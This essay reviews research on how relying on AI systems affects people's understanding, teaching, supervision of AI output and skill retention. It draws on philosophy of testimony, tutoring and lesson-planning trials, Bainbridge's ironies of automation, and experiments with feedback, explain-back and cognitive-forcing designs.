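Suppose she has to teach the weights to a class. If her example is a study in which doctors gave more of a drug to older patients, the class will see no need for weights, because the drug doesn't change anyone's age and an ordinary regression that includes age would work. Her example needs something that influences the dose and then changes in response to the drug, like blood pressure in her own study.

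Then another student weights the patients correctly but also adds every blood-pressure reading to the regression, to be safe. This makes his estimate of the benefit too small, as it would be in the ordinary regression that the first student suggested. A teacher who understands the method can guess that he made this mistake because he believes adding a variable never does any harm. If she knows only the AI's page, she can see that his number differs from hers but can't tell what he was thinking.

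By now the epidemiologist could have memorised the answer to the original question. But the student might then ask why she couldn't add only the reading from before the first dose. That would leave the benefit intact, but it wouldn't account for later visits, when doctors changed the dose in response to new readings. Her memorised answer doesn't cover this. A borrowed explanation covers the questions its author expected, but good students tend to ask follow-up questions about the answer they have just heard.

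A teacher also has to admit the limits of an explanation. The weights can correct only for reasons that doctors wrote down, and she can't warn the class about this unless she knows that the method depends on those records. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, observe that coaches and teachers can usually put their judgement into words but know that the words only approximate it. Someone who repeats the AI's page has no such judgement to compare it with, and may assume that the page is complete.

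### Can one person give another understanding?

If a colleague tells you that a meeting is off, you now know that it is off. Philosophers call this learning by *testimony*, and they disagree about whether understanding can pass between people in the same way. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, examines several arguments that it can't. One of them fits the view that understanding consists of abilities:

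1. Understanding is a kind of intellectual ability.
2. Telling people things cannot give them an ability.
3. Therefore, telling people things cannot give them understanding.

Hazlett rejects the claim that understanding is an ability. He thinks that people can explain climate change, and predict what a policy would do about it, because they already understand it. The abilities are then consequences of understanding, and the argument fails even if nobody can pass on an ability by talking. (Knowing a fact also brings an ability to draw conclusions from it, and people can certainly pass on facts.)

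He also suspects that telling people something can sometimes give them an ability. His example is the chef Jacques Pépin's test for meat. If you touch your thumb lightly with your index finger and press the muscle below the thumb, it feels as firm as rare meat. As you add the other fingers one at a time, it feels like medium-rare, then medium, then well-done meat. Most people can use the test the first time they try, because they can already judge firmness and need only something to compare the meat with. Similarly, a biostatistician might need one sentence to understand the epidemiologist's weights, while someone who has never encountered regression would need a course.

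Another argument is that understanding is an achievement and being told something is not. Hazlett replies that some understanding takes no effort. If you come home and find the dog chewing a piece of a shredded pillow, you understand at once what happened. Learning from an expert's testimony can be hard work, because you have to follow what the expert means and judge whether to trust them.

Hazlett's most useful reply is that testimony includes explanations, in which people use comparisons and answer questions, as well as separate statements. Separate statements alone might well fail to convey how things fit together. Alfred Hitchcock is supposed to have explained suspense by contrasting a bomb that explodes under a table, which is only a surprise, with one that doesn't explode. The philosopher Greco notes that a course of history lectures seems to pass on understanding, so everyone in this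 debate has to explain how that happens.

Hazlett makes a good case that explaining can pass on understanding. That doesn't help the epidemiologist, because the kind of explaining he describes often involves a conversation, which she couldn't sustain. The student could come to know from her that the weights were necessary, but she couldn't explain why.

### A teacher who doesn't believe the lesson

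The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, quoted in Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission*, invented a case in which a teacher passes on something she doesn't know herself. Stella, a devout creationist, teaches nine- and ten-year-olds. She thinks she has a duty to present what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable sources and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils seem to come away knowing this, although Stella doesn't believe it and most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it.

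Lackey's story doesn't settle whether Stella understands evolution, because careful notes would be enough for her to teach the sentence in the story. In *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, Carter and Gordon (2016) therefore imagine her as a university professor who teaches advanced seminars on evolution and whose colleagues admire her grasp of it. They argue that even this Stella doesn't understand evolution. She can follow and give explanations, but she doesn't conclude from the evidence that modern humans evolved.

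This verdict treats accepting a theory as part of understanding it. Judged by what she can do, the professor understands a great deal about what the theory implies, and she could answer a student's unexpected question about it. The epidemiologist has the opposite problem, since she believes the weights work but can't say why. For teaching, grasping the subject seems to matter more than believing in it.

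Carter and Nickel also describe someone who has neither. Rupert has laryngitis and his internet connection has failed, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the provider and repeats the instructions aloud. Ian doesn't understand any of them, but Rupert uses them to fix the connection. Some philosophers wouldn't count this as testimony, because Ian is acting more like an answering machine than a witness.

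A person who reads out an AI's explanation word for word is in Ian's position. The listener may still learn something, and may even come to understand the subject better than the person reading if the explanation is good and the listener knows enough. But any further question has to go back to the AI. Rupert knows that Ian is only relaying a message, but the epidemiologist's audience assumed she was speaking as an expert, so they had no reason to put their questions to anyone else.

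A listener may be able to gain knowledge from an AI whether or not the AI itself knows anything. Carter and Nickel imagine three physicists who discover and confirm a new particle but reject the result on religious grounds, and a teacher who also rejects it but teaches it anyway. They argue that her students can learn that the particle exists, even though neither she nor the physicists knew it. If they are right, reliable methods can give a listener knowledge that the speaker lacks, though Carter and Nickel do not claim the same about understanding.

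### What people learn by explaining

People who let an AI system write their explanations also lose an opportunity to learn. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues studied how students learned from worked examples. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (Wang, 2026) reports that students in that study who explained to themselves how each step followed from a principle, which psychologists call *self-explanation*, could use what they learned on later problems and referred back to the examples less. The students chose how much to explain, so the better students may simply have been more inclined to explain the steps.

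Explaining to other people can help too, but the benefit seems to depend on recalling some of the material from memory. In a 2018 experiment by Aloysius Koh and colleagues, people studied a topic, and some then taught it, either without notes or from a script. A week later, those who had taught without notes understood the topic better than people who hadn't taught it, but those who had used a script did not. People who had recalled the material without teaching anyone did about as well as those who had taught without notes. So the epidemiologist would probably have learned little by reading the AI's page aloud to her audience. If she had put it away and tried to write her own slide about why the weights were necessary, she might have got stuck at the point where the student later stopped her.

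Wang describes a loss that can occur even when a writer fully understands what the AI wrote. In his example, a researcher has written that a proposed mechanism explains why an outcome keeps recurring, but her evidence shows only that it recurs. While trying to tone the sentence down, she returns to her notes, where she has grouped several reports under the heading "persistence through change". In some, the outcome stayed the same after the procedure changed. In another, the process continued but the outcome changed. She is wondering what these reports have in common when she asks an AI system to revise the sentence. It replies that the outcome recurred but that the observations don't establish the mechanism.

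The revision is accurate and she understands why, so she accepts it and moves on. Wang suggests that if she had kept trying, she might have thought of a process that adjusts to changes in procedure, which could explain both the stable outcomes and the exception. He calls what happened instead *early epistemic settlement*, because an adequate answer ended her attempt before the idea had formed. Her next request to the AI starts from the revised sentence, so she moves further and further from the puzzle in her notes. She can't easily judge what she is missing because she never had the idea.

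Wang accepts that a good editor could have interrupted her in the same way, but an AI system is available at every sentence. His argument rests on an invented case, and he has no data on how often abandoned attempts would have led to something useful. Many would not have, and a researcher who saves an afternoon on one paragraph may have a better idea about the next. Experiments offer some indirect support for his argument. In one that Wang cites, by Qin and colleagues, people's ideas resembled the AI's suggestions more closely if they used it from the start than if they first worked alone.

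### Tutors and teachers who use AI

Tutors can still teach better with suggestions they didn't think of themselves. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 783 professional online tutors, who taught maths by chat to about 1,000 pupils in the southern United States. For seven weeks in spring 2024, about half the tutors could press a button during a lesson to see three suggested replies to the pupil. The researchers had based the suggestions on recordings of experienced teachers thinking aloud. Tutors could edit the suggestions, ask for others or ignore them.

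Pupils had to pass a short test on each topic before moving to the next.

| Tutors | Lessons in which the pupil passed, tutor without AI | Tutor with access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |

Tutors with access to the AI tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning more often and gave generic praise, such as "That's a good try!", less often. Pupils' end-of-year maths scores showed no significant improvement, but most pupils had switched between tutors with and without the tool, so any effect on those scores would have been hard to detect.

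The trial is good evidence that AI can supply teaching technique, but it offers less evidence about teachers who don't understand their subject. These tutors were paid professionals who averaged about two years' experience at the company, and the pupils were mostly between eight and twelve. Some tutors valued the tool's explanations of harder topics, such as the difference between a mean and a median. Others found its suggestions "too smart" and had to simplify them, which takes some understanding of both the maths and the child.

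More recent models can write much of the tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Expert tutors read every message the AI drafted and edited it until they were happy to send it. They approved 76.4% of the drafts after changing at most two characters. Pupils who had this help solved 66.2% of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who chatted with human tutors alone. Because experts approved the messages, the trial can't show what would happen if novices approved them.

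Studies of AI use by classroom teachers have often looked at preparation time. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Could using ChatGPT and guide cut teachers’ planning time?* reports a trial with 259 teachers in England, in which those who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31% less time planning lessons. Miller, in *Should we use AI to plan our lessons?*, adds that the evaluators found no evidence of a difference in the quality of the materials. In autumn 2025, another trial randomly assigned primary teachers to use or avoid a lesson planner called Aila for ten weeks. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, this trial also compared preparation time and the quality of materials. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, objects that saving teachers time is different from improving what pupils learn. He points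 to *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a randomised field experiment by Alp Sungu, Benjamin Lira and Angela Duckworth.

Neither the tutoring trials nor the lesson-planning trials tested whether teachers taught better or worse once they no longer had the AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, separates how much AI helps people while they use it from what they can do afterwards on their own. Tutor CoPilot clearly helped tutors while they used it. Wang and colleagues also describe it as building tutors' skills, but they leave how well tutors retain those skills to future work.

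Researchers could find out whether tutors like those in the Tutor CoPilot trial learned from the tool by scoring their teaching before they had it and after they lost it. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) describes a system that could do this scoring from transcripts of real maths lessons. The study followed 86 tutors through six short training lessons, and how well they did in training predicted how well they later taught. The quality of their teaching when they had a chance to use the skills rose slightly, from 65.5% to 68.1%.

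Results from other kinds of work suggest that some benefit may remain after the AI is taken away, at least briefly. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people with less education still did modestly better on a follow-up exercise without it, and the researchers found no sign of harm to anyone. But the exercise came straight after the main task and didn't require people to apply the same skills to a new task.

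### Supervising work one no longer does

Someone responsible for an AI system's output has to catch its errors. Catching many of them requires understanding the work, and people maintain that understanding largely by doing the work themselves. If the AI does the work instead, the people responsible for the AI will gradually get worse at supervising it. Rousse and Scapini think many professionals already have to supervise work they couldn't do themselves.

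The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, before language models. She wrote that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Operators who only watch a process lose their skill at controlling it. Bainbridge explained that a skilled operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching, a formerly skilled operator may overshoot too, and can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they most need that skill. They also need to know how the plant behaves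 to think of a remedy, and people retain such knowledge by using it and seeing the results.

Monitoring is hard in itself. Bainbridge cited experiments which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. And if a computer makes decisions because it makes them better than people do, the operator has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

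Some of this also applies to AI systems that write and analyse. An epidemiologist who has not specified a model for five years may read an AI's specification as passively as a plant operator reads a steady dial. But she can spend a week on an analysis, run tests and ask a colleague, whereas the operator may have to act within seconds.

Supervisors can also catch some errors without being able to do the work. A hospital manager who can't operate can still compare surgeons' death rates. Similarly, the epidemiologist tests her code on simulated data. These checks work for errors that someone thought to test for. If the real doctors had based doses on something they never recorded, her code would still pass, because she would have left that factor out of the simulation. Only someone who knew both the clinic and the method would suspect the problem.

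Experiments support parts of the argument. Very experienced radiologists were less swayed by wrong AI suggestions than inexperienced ones, and developers who learned a library with AI did worse than those who learned it without, especially on debugging. Colonoscopy studies have found conflicting results on whether experts lose skills they already have.

People can also easily blame missing expertise for errors that have another cause. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, discusses an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. On a task that the AI couldn't solve correctly, consultants who used it did about 19 percentage points worse than similar consultants who worked without it. The commentary says that those using AI lacked the expertise to detect the errors. But since the consultants without AI did better,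 many of those who went wrong could probably have solved the task alone. They seem to have overrelied on the AI instead of using knowledge they already had, so more training in the subject might not have helped them much.

It is unclear whether supervising AI gives people enough practice to stay good at it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews research on whether people who check things with AI get better at checking alone. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, participants were more accurate while the AI helped them. Their accuracy before getting help didn't detectably improve between sessions, and their accuracy on new items right after using the AI fell over the weeks. The review also cites work by Karny and colleagues that found neither learning nor a loss of skill afterwards.

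### Letting other systems catch the errors

People may not need to catch the errors themselves. A second AI system can read every line of the first one's code without losing attention after half an hour, as a person would. In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid. This is a strong reply, and Bainbridge accepted part of it, since she thought automatic alarms had to do the routine watching.

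A second AI system is less useful for checking the first if both make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 analyses and gets 50 wrong. If a second system catches 80% of every kind of error, 10 wrong analyses get through. But suppose 30 of the 50 rest on an assumption both systems share, such as that medical records are complete. The second system then misses all 30 and catches 16 of the other 20, so 34 get through. A person who knows the records are incomplete could catch those 30, even if both systems are far better than she is at everything else.

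Formal checks don't share the AI's assumptions in this way, but they prove something narrower. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, a study of recent AI-assisted results in information theory, Tian and Narayanan (2026) point out that a proof checker establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that it matches the theorem in the paper, which can be difficult. When a result rests on a computation, a program may certify the computation exactly, but the theorem remains provisional until someone checks the argument connecting the two. Tian and Narayanan also note that a formal proof doesn't by itself explain the ideas behind a result, so it isn't enough for a teacher.

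These checks therefore weaken the supervision argument without refuting it. Not everyone who uses an AI system has to understand its output well enough to catch every error. A hospital might need only a few people who understand weighting well. They would decide what the systems should check and investigate when two systems disagree. As AI systems improve, these people may find fewer errors, which would make their work seem unnecessary and give them less practice at it.

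### Where future experts will come from

Bainbridge worried that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Several writers now share this worry about AI and office work. Brookings argues that today's gains from AI come largely from people who built their judgement before they had AI. They know what to ask and when to distrust an answer because they spent years drafting memos and being corrected. AI now does many of the tasks once given to beginners, so firms hire fewer beginners and may be short of senior staff in 15 years.

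Firms may do this even if they foresee the problem. A firm that trains juniors bears the cost, but competitors can hire them away once they are useful. Interviewed by Morantz in *When AI Agents Are Too Smart for Our Own Good*, the economist Christopher Cotton describes a similar problem for juniors. If two junior lawyers compete for promotion and their firm counts the briefs they write, each does better by using AI heavily, whatever the other does. So both do, and both learn less than they wanted to. Cotton compares this to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which two people each make the choice that is best for them and both end up worse off.

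So far, the data concern jobs. Brookings cites an analysis of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It found that since generative AI tools became widespread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 16% in relative terms, while employment of older workers in the same occupations has held steady. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied 280,000 firms and found that those adopting generative AI cut back on junior hiring compared with those that didn't, mostly without laying off the juniors they already had.

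Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in many ways, so AI may not explain the whole difference. Neither study measured what anyone had learned. The juniors whom firms still hire might learn more slowly because AI does their routine work, or faster because they move on to harder cases sooner. When patent lawyers used AI for three months, some juniors seem to have learned more slowly and others faster.

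The predicted shortage can't have appeared yet, since people who began their careers in 2023 are still juniors. Cotton expects expertise to become more valuable as it becomes rarer, which would give some people a reason to acquire it despite the pressure. AI may also do much of senior experts' current work by the time today's beginners would have replaced them, in which case fewer experts might be enough. If it doesn't, employers that didn't hire beginners will need a decade or more to train new experts.

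## How can people test and protect their understanding?

Experts can check their own understanding of a piece of work, even though few can change whom their employer hires. The epidemiologist could have found the gap in her understanding the night before her talk by testing whether she could explain the method, predict its results, spot errors in it and handle a new case.

### Tests a person can run alone

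She could start by closing the AI's page, writing down why the analysis uses weights instead of adding blood pressure to the regression, and then comparing her version with the page. If she had written only that the weights "adjust for risk", she would have learned what they are for but not why they work. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings after a similar exercise. But she marks her own answer, and an explanation with a missing step can look complete to someone who doesn't know the step exists.

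Predictions are easier to mark. She already has simulated patients, for whom she chose the drug's true effect. Suppose she changes the simulation so that the drug prevents strokes without lowering blood pressure. Before running it, she writes down how far apart she expects the results of the weighted analysis and the ordinary regression that includes blood pressure to be. They should now almost agree, because holding blood pressure constant no longer removes any of the drug's benefit. If she predicted that the regression would still be badly wrong, she has missed that the error comes from the drug's effect on blood pressure, and she probably thinks weighting is a generally better way to adjust for it.

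To test whether she can spot errors, she needs someone else to plant them. She could ask an AI system for six copies of the code, some with an error and some without, and put the original away. One copy might calculate the chance of each dose from a blood-pressure reading taken after the doctor had chosen the dose. That code would run and give a plausible answer. If she misses the error, she shouldn't count her reading of the code as a check on it, however well she can explain the method. The correct copies show whether she also reports errors that aren't there. The test is a little easier than ordinary work, where nobody warns her that there may be an error.

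A nearby problem works best if it looks familiar but has a different solution. If doctors in a study of the same drug set the dose at the first visit and never changed it, an ordinary regression that included the first reading would be enough, because the drug can't affect a reading taken before anyone took it. Her asthma study has the original difficulty, because doctors raise the dose when a patient's breathing gets worse and the inhaler then improves it. If she thinks only the blood-pressure study needs weights, she has linked the method to a topic instead of to the reason for using it.

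These tests draw on research into explanation and recall, done mostly with students and the general public. That research doesn't show whether experts who test themselves this way go on to make fewer mistakes with AI. But the testing takes only an evening, and if she failed, she would know what to study, or at least to bring a statistician to the talk.

### An examination on one's own paper

People can skip a test they set themselves. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) proposes that journals, universities and funders examine authors on the work they submit. The name combines the GRE, an American university entrance test, with the CAPTCHA puzzles websites use to block bots. An AI system reads the paper and the author's account of their contribution, then writes questions and marks the answers. The exam is meant to measure the author's "capacity to verify", the knowledge and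 reasoning they would need to assess their own part of the paper critically.

| Question type | What the author has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Pick the version of a claim that matches the paper | Which of four survey scales had a reliability score of 0.82? |
| Unstated rationale | Justify a choice that the paper doesn't explain | Why did some survey scenarios always come before others? |
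| Background knowledge | Explain a concept that the paper takes for granted | What does this statistical test do, and why does it matter here? |
| Failure mode | Say when the method or finding would break down | When might learners stop preferring computer hints to a teacher's help? |

In a trial, 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, mostly PhD students in computing and cognitive science, took the exam. Each answered eight questions, two of each type, about one of their own papers, and another eight about an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before. They had 15 minutes for each paper and did not know exactly what the exam was for.

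Participants averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on unfamiliar ones. The AUC was 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen own-paper score would be higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score about nine times in ten. The planted-error questions hardly distinguished own papers from unfamiliar ones (AUC 0.595), because participants could search the paper for the answer. Without those questions, the overall AUC rose to 0.934. An author testing themselves should therefore prefer questions that the text doesn't answer.

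The trial compared people's exam scores on their own papers with their scores on papers they barely knew. It didn't include the people the exam is meant to catch, who sign AI-written work that they don't understand. Such an author could spend weeks reading the paper and asking an AI to explain it, while these participants had a day and little reason to prepare. One participant asked an AI to walk them through the unfamiliar paper and still scored 1.3, compared with 51 on their own paper. But another scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper after five minutes' preparation, almost as much as the 53.1 they got on their own paper. That high score is a failure if the exam is supposed to prove authorship, but it may be correct if the exam is supposed to measure understanding, since an expert can understand a paper that someone else wrote.

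Even at the best cut-off the researchers found, about 20% of authors would fail the exam on their own papers. Suppose 1,000 authors take the exam and 50 of them don't understand their work. The exam would wrongly flag about 190 of the other 950. Even if it also caught all 50, roughly four out of five flagged authors would understand their work. Payan and colleagues accept that a low score alone shouldn't count as proof of misconduct.

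Some low scores revealed real gaps in understanding. One participant, who scored 17.5 on background questions about their own paper, said of the statistics in their field, "we don't really understand super why sometimes." Their position is much like the epidemiologist's. Other low scores resulted from how answers were marked. A participant who lost marks for explaining something they had invented objected, "I made this up myself". Sixteen participants disagreed with some of the marking, and three got questions about work a co-author had done.

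The exam took little time, and most participants liked it. One asked for a copy of the questions to study, and another was shocked that nobody had asked them one of the questions before. But a participant who did badly on a paper close to their own field began to wonder whether they misunderstood the field, even though they had suspected that the paper was flawed. So a confident machine marker can make people doubt things they do know. Of the methods here, this exam has come closest to being tested on experts, though most of them were early in their careers.

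### Feedback on how people use AI

Exams reveal gaps in understanding after the work is finished, but some researchers have tried to change how people use AI while they work. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems with an assistant that gave only guidance unless they explicitly asked for the full answer. They then took a six-problem test without AI.

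Some participants got a short message after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. It didn't tell them to use the assistant less. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points weren't worth any money.

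| Group | Practice problems with a full answer requested | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a participant would ask for a full answer (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51). These ratios compare the two groups that got feedback with the two AI groups that didn't. The points had no significant effect on either outcome, but they made people use the assistant less overall, perhaps by discouraging them from asking for anything, including hints that wouldn't have lost them any points.

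The evidence for feedback is promising but weak. The range for the first ratio is 0.22 to 1.00 and for the second 0.98 to 2.33, so both barely include 1, which would mean no effect. The results were significant only because the researchers had planned to test for effects in one direction. People who got feedback did about as well as those who had never had AI, so at best feedback prevented the small loss seen in the group with AI alone, which scored only three points lower than the group without AI.

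Feedback seems to have worked by making people less likely to keep asking for full answers. People were about as likely to ask for at least one full answer with feedback as without it, but after asking for one, they asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without. Feedback did not make them better at judging how well they would do on the test, so people may be able to protect a skill without becoming more aware of how good they are at it.

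The message took only a moment to read, and people who got it didn't report working harder than those with AI alone. It's unclear whether it would help experts. An online volunteer doing fractions is there to practise, but an epidemiologist with a deadline might dismiss a message telling her she had asked for the whole analysis, because that was what she wanted.

### Chatbots that ask for an explanation

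AI systems can also hold back their answers or ask users for something in return. The guided tutor in the Turkish school trial did this and avoided the harm the ordinary chatbot caused. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared three such designs with a standard chatbot. Each of the 85 participants, who were students and recent graduates aged 19 to 27, used one of the four systems to learn a university-level concept and solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins.

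In the *explain-back* mode, the chatbot answered a question, asked the user to explain the answer in their own words, and corrected any mistakes. In the *contrastive* mode, it presented counterarguments and tempting wrong alternatives. In the *guided hints* mode, it broke the problem into steps and gave the full solution only after the user had tried.

The largest gain in understanding came from guided hints on the coin puzzle. It was 1.14 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with hints understood the puzzle better than about 87% of those with the standard chatbot. On the concept task, no difference in understanding was statistically significant.

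People's ratings of their own understanding matched their results best in the explain-back mode. On the concept task, people with the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3, which is 91 and 63 when converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had to explain the answer back rated themselves at 4.32 and scored 2.36, or 83 and 79 on the same scale. The conversion is rough, because people rating their understanding aren't predicting their scores, and each group had only about 21 people. But the result fits the experiments on zippers.

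So people solved the puzzle best in one mode but assessed themselves best in another. The epidemiologist, whose analysis was correct but who overestimated her understanding, might have got more from explaining the page back.

Eleftheriou and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload, but on the concept task, people who exchanged more messages with the explain-back chatbot tended to be more frustrated. The researchers worry that people will abandon a tool that makes them feel less capable, even if the feeling is accurate. They measured understanding straight after each task and did not test what anyone remembered later or could do without AI. They also did not test experts working in their own fields. Some participants may have wanted the new designs to succeed, because the researchers recruited partly through personal networks.

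### Answering before the AI does

People who see the AI's answer first can find it hard to know what they would have thought without it. *Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Doctors used such methods before AI, including checklists and rules that make them name a second possible diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after answering, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

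The forcing designs undid only part of the harm caused by wrong AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion removed the ingredient it picked 64% of the time and chose the right one 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, they removed the AI's pick 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who worked without AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions.

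Forcing also didn't make people more accurate overall. They chose the best replacement 33% of the time with forcing, 35% with AI but no forcing, and 17% with no AI. They did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, but they seem to have lost that gain by taking less of its good advice. They also found the forcing designs more complex. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less, so a company that chose the design users liked best might choose the one that misled them most. Forcing also helped mainly people who enjoy thinking hard, and they may need it least.

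The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. But answering first has the advantage of leaving a record of what people thought before they saw the AI's answer.

Many AI systems now propose a plan before doing the work, which gives people another chance to think. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans in AI-Assisted Writing*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted flaw, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, some people had to name an assumption behind one step of the plan, and others had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed.

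Naming assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't make the task feel harder, but people thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse. It would have helped the epidemiologist to ask what the AI's plan assumed about the medical records. The plan assumed that doctors had written down every reason for the dose, which she could check by phoning a clinic.

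Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations. They did worst among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. Involving people more can even make things worse. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of what eye doctors think of ways to counter such biases, describes research by Solomon in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system followed its advice more often, whether or not it was accurate.

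#### A proposal for scientists

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (October 2026) proposed that scientists apply the same order to their results, interpreting their findings before asking an AI what they mean. They also proposed that scientists adopt a method only once they understand it well enough to judge whether it suits the problem, which the epidemiologist did not do.

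Heidari and Mohseni propose limits on what scientists delegate to AI, even assuming that AI is already more accurate than people at the core tasks of science. They argue that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world. Scientists could delegate a task only if the scientific community could still explain, defend and contest the results, and kept the skills to do so. People would also keep control over which questions matter and what findings mean.

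They recommend thinking before opening a chatbot, but only as good practice, because nobody can see whether a researcher did so. Reviewers and examiners can check whether a named author can defend the conclusion without AI. This test is sensible because it needs no monitoring and applies equally to people who borrowed their interpretation from a colleague.

Heidari and Mohseni have not tested the proposal, and their evidence that order matters is indirect. They say it matters even when the AI is right, and cite the mammography experiment in which suggested ratings swayed radiologists. That experiment shows that wrong suggestions make people less accurate, but it doesn't show that people understand a correct interpretation less well if they read it first.

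Their own paper shows how the practice might work. Heidari wrote the thesis, outline and first draft without AI, then used Claude for criticism and much of the later drafting. The wording of the paper's central definition and of its test for delegation came from Claude's suggestions. This is acceptable by the paper's standard if the two of them can defend that wording, which any reader could check by asking them.

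The main drawback of interpreting first is the time it takes. If a result takes a month to produce, an afternoon spent thinking about it adds little delay, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient may have time to do this only in difficult cases.

### Practising without AI

Regular work without AI is the most obvious way to protect an existing skill, but there is little direct evidence on how much of it experts need. None of the colonoscopy studies assigned doctors to a schedule of unaided procedures to test whether this preserved their skills. If the fall in Poland was a real loss of skill, it happened to doctors who were still doing hundreds of procedures without AI, so practice alone may not be enough.

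The airline pilots had more trouble with mental tasks than with flying by hand. This suggests that the epidemiologist should mainly practise choosing the variables, specifying the model and estimating the answer in advance.

This also reduces the time practice takes. Suppose an analysis takes her two days alone and half a day with AI. If she does every tenth one alone, ten analyses take six and a half days instead of five. Spending an hour specifying the model and predicting the result before the AI writes the code would add little more than a day over the ten, and she would practice every time. She should keep these notes, because in two years her first attempts from today will be her only baseline for judging whether she is getting worse.

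Heidari and Mohseni recommend that beginners work without AI on the parts of research that build skill until senior colleagues judge them competent. They set no fixed number of repetitions and would let beginners rely on AI more as their competence grows. They cite the experiment with developers who learned a new library. It supports the worry about learning with AI but did not test when beginners can safely start using AI again.

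Unaided practice can also be unpopular, as METR found when it recruited developers for its second trial.

### When a full answer is one request away

A method that helps in an experiment won't help at work if people avoid it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* analyses 500 conversations between university students and AI tools, drawn from five datasets. In four of the datasets, the tools were optional and built to teach, with guiding questions or practice exercises. In the fifth, computer science students could use an unrestricted assistant for all their coursework.

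Students mainly wanted answers in 92% of conversations with the unrestricted assistant, and still did in 66.5% of those with the teaching tools. When the AI offered guidance, students ignored it 49% of the time, and often reworded the question or demanded the answer instead. In one biochemistry course that used two chatbots in turn, students resisted guidance from the stricter one about twice as much, though it came later in the semester, when they may also have been more tired. Students left the optional tools until they were desperate, and nearly 60% of one tool's use for the semester fell in a single exam week.

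An AI model classified most of these conversations, and it agreed with the researchers' ratings only fairly well. The courses also differed in other ways besides their tools. A student who wants an answer isn't always avoiding work. One of the tools was for practising past exam questions, where looking up the answer afterwards is part of the exercise.

People skip optional exercises in experiments too. In the contrastive mode that Eleftheriou and colleagues tested, users saw about two and a half quizzes per task and answered fewer than one. Most participants liked the new designs, but the researchers expect many to stay with the chatbots they already use.

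An assistant's default behavior may matter more than its users' good intentions. The assistant in *Designing Against Deskilling* gave only guidance unless asked for more, and fewer than 40% of the people with AI alone ever requested a full answer. In the similar fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. The two groups of volunteers may have differed in other ways, but having to ask for the solution seems to discourage some people.

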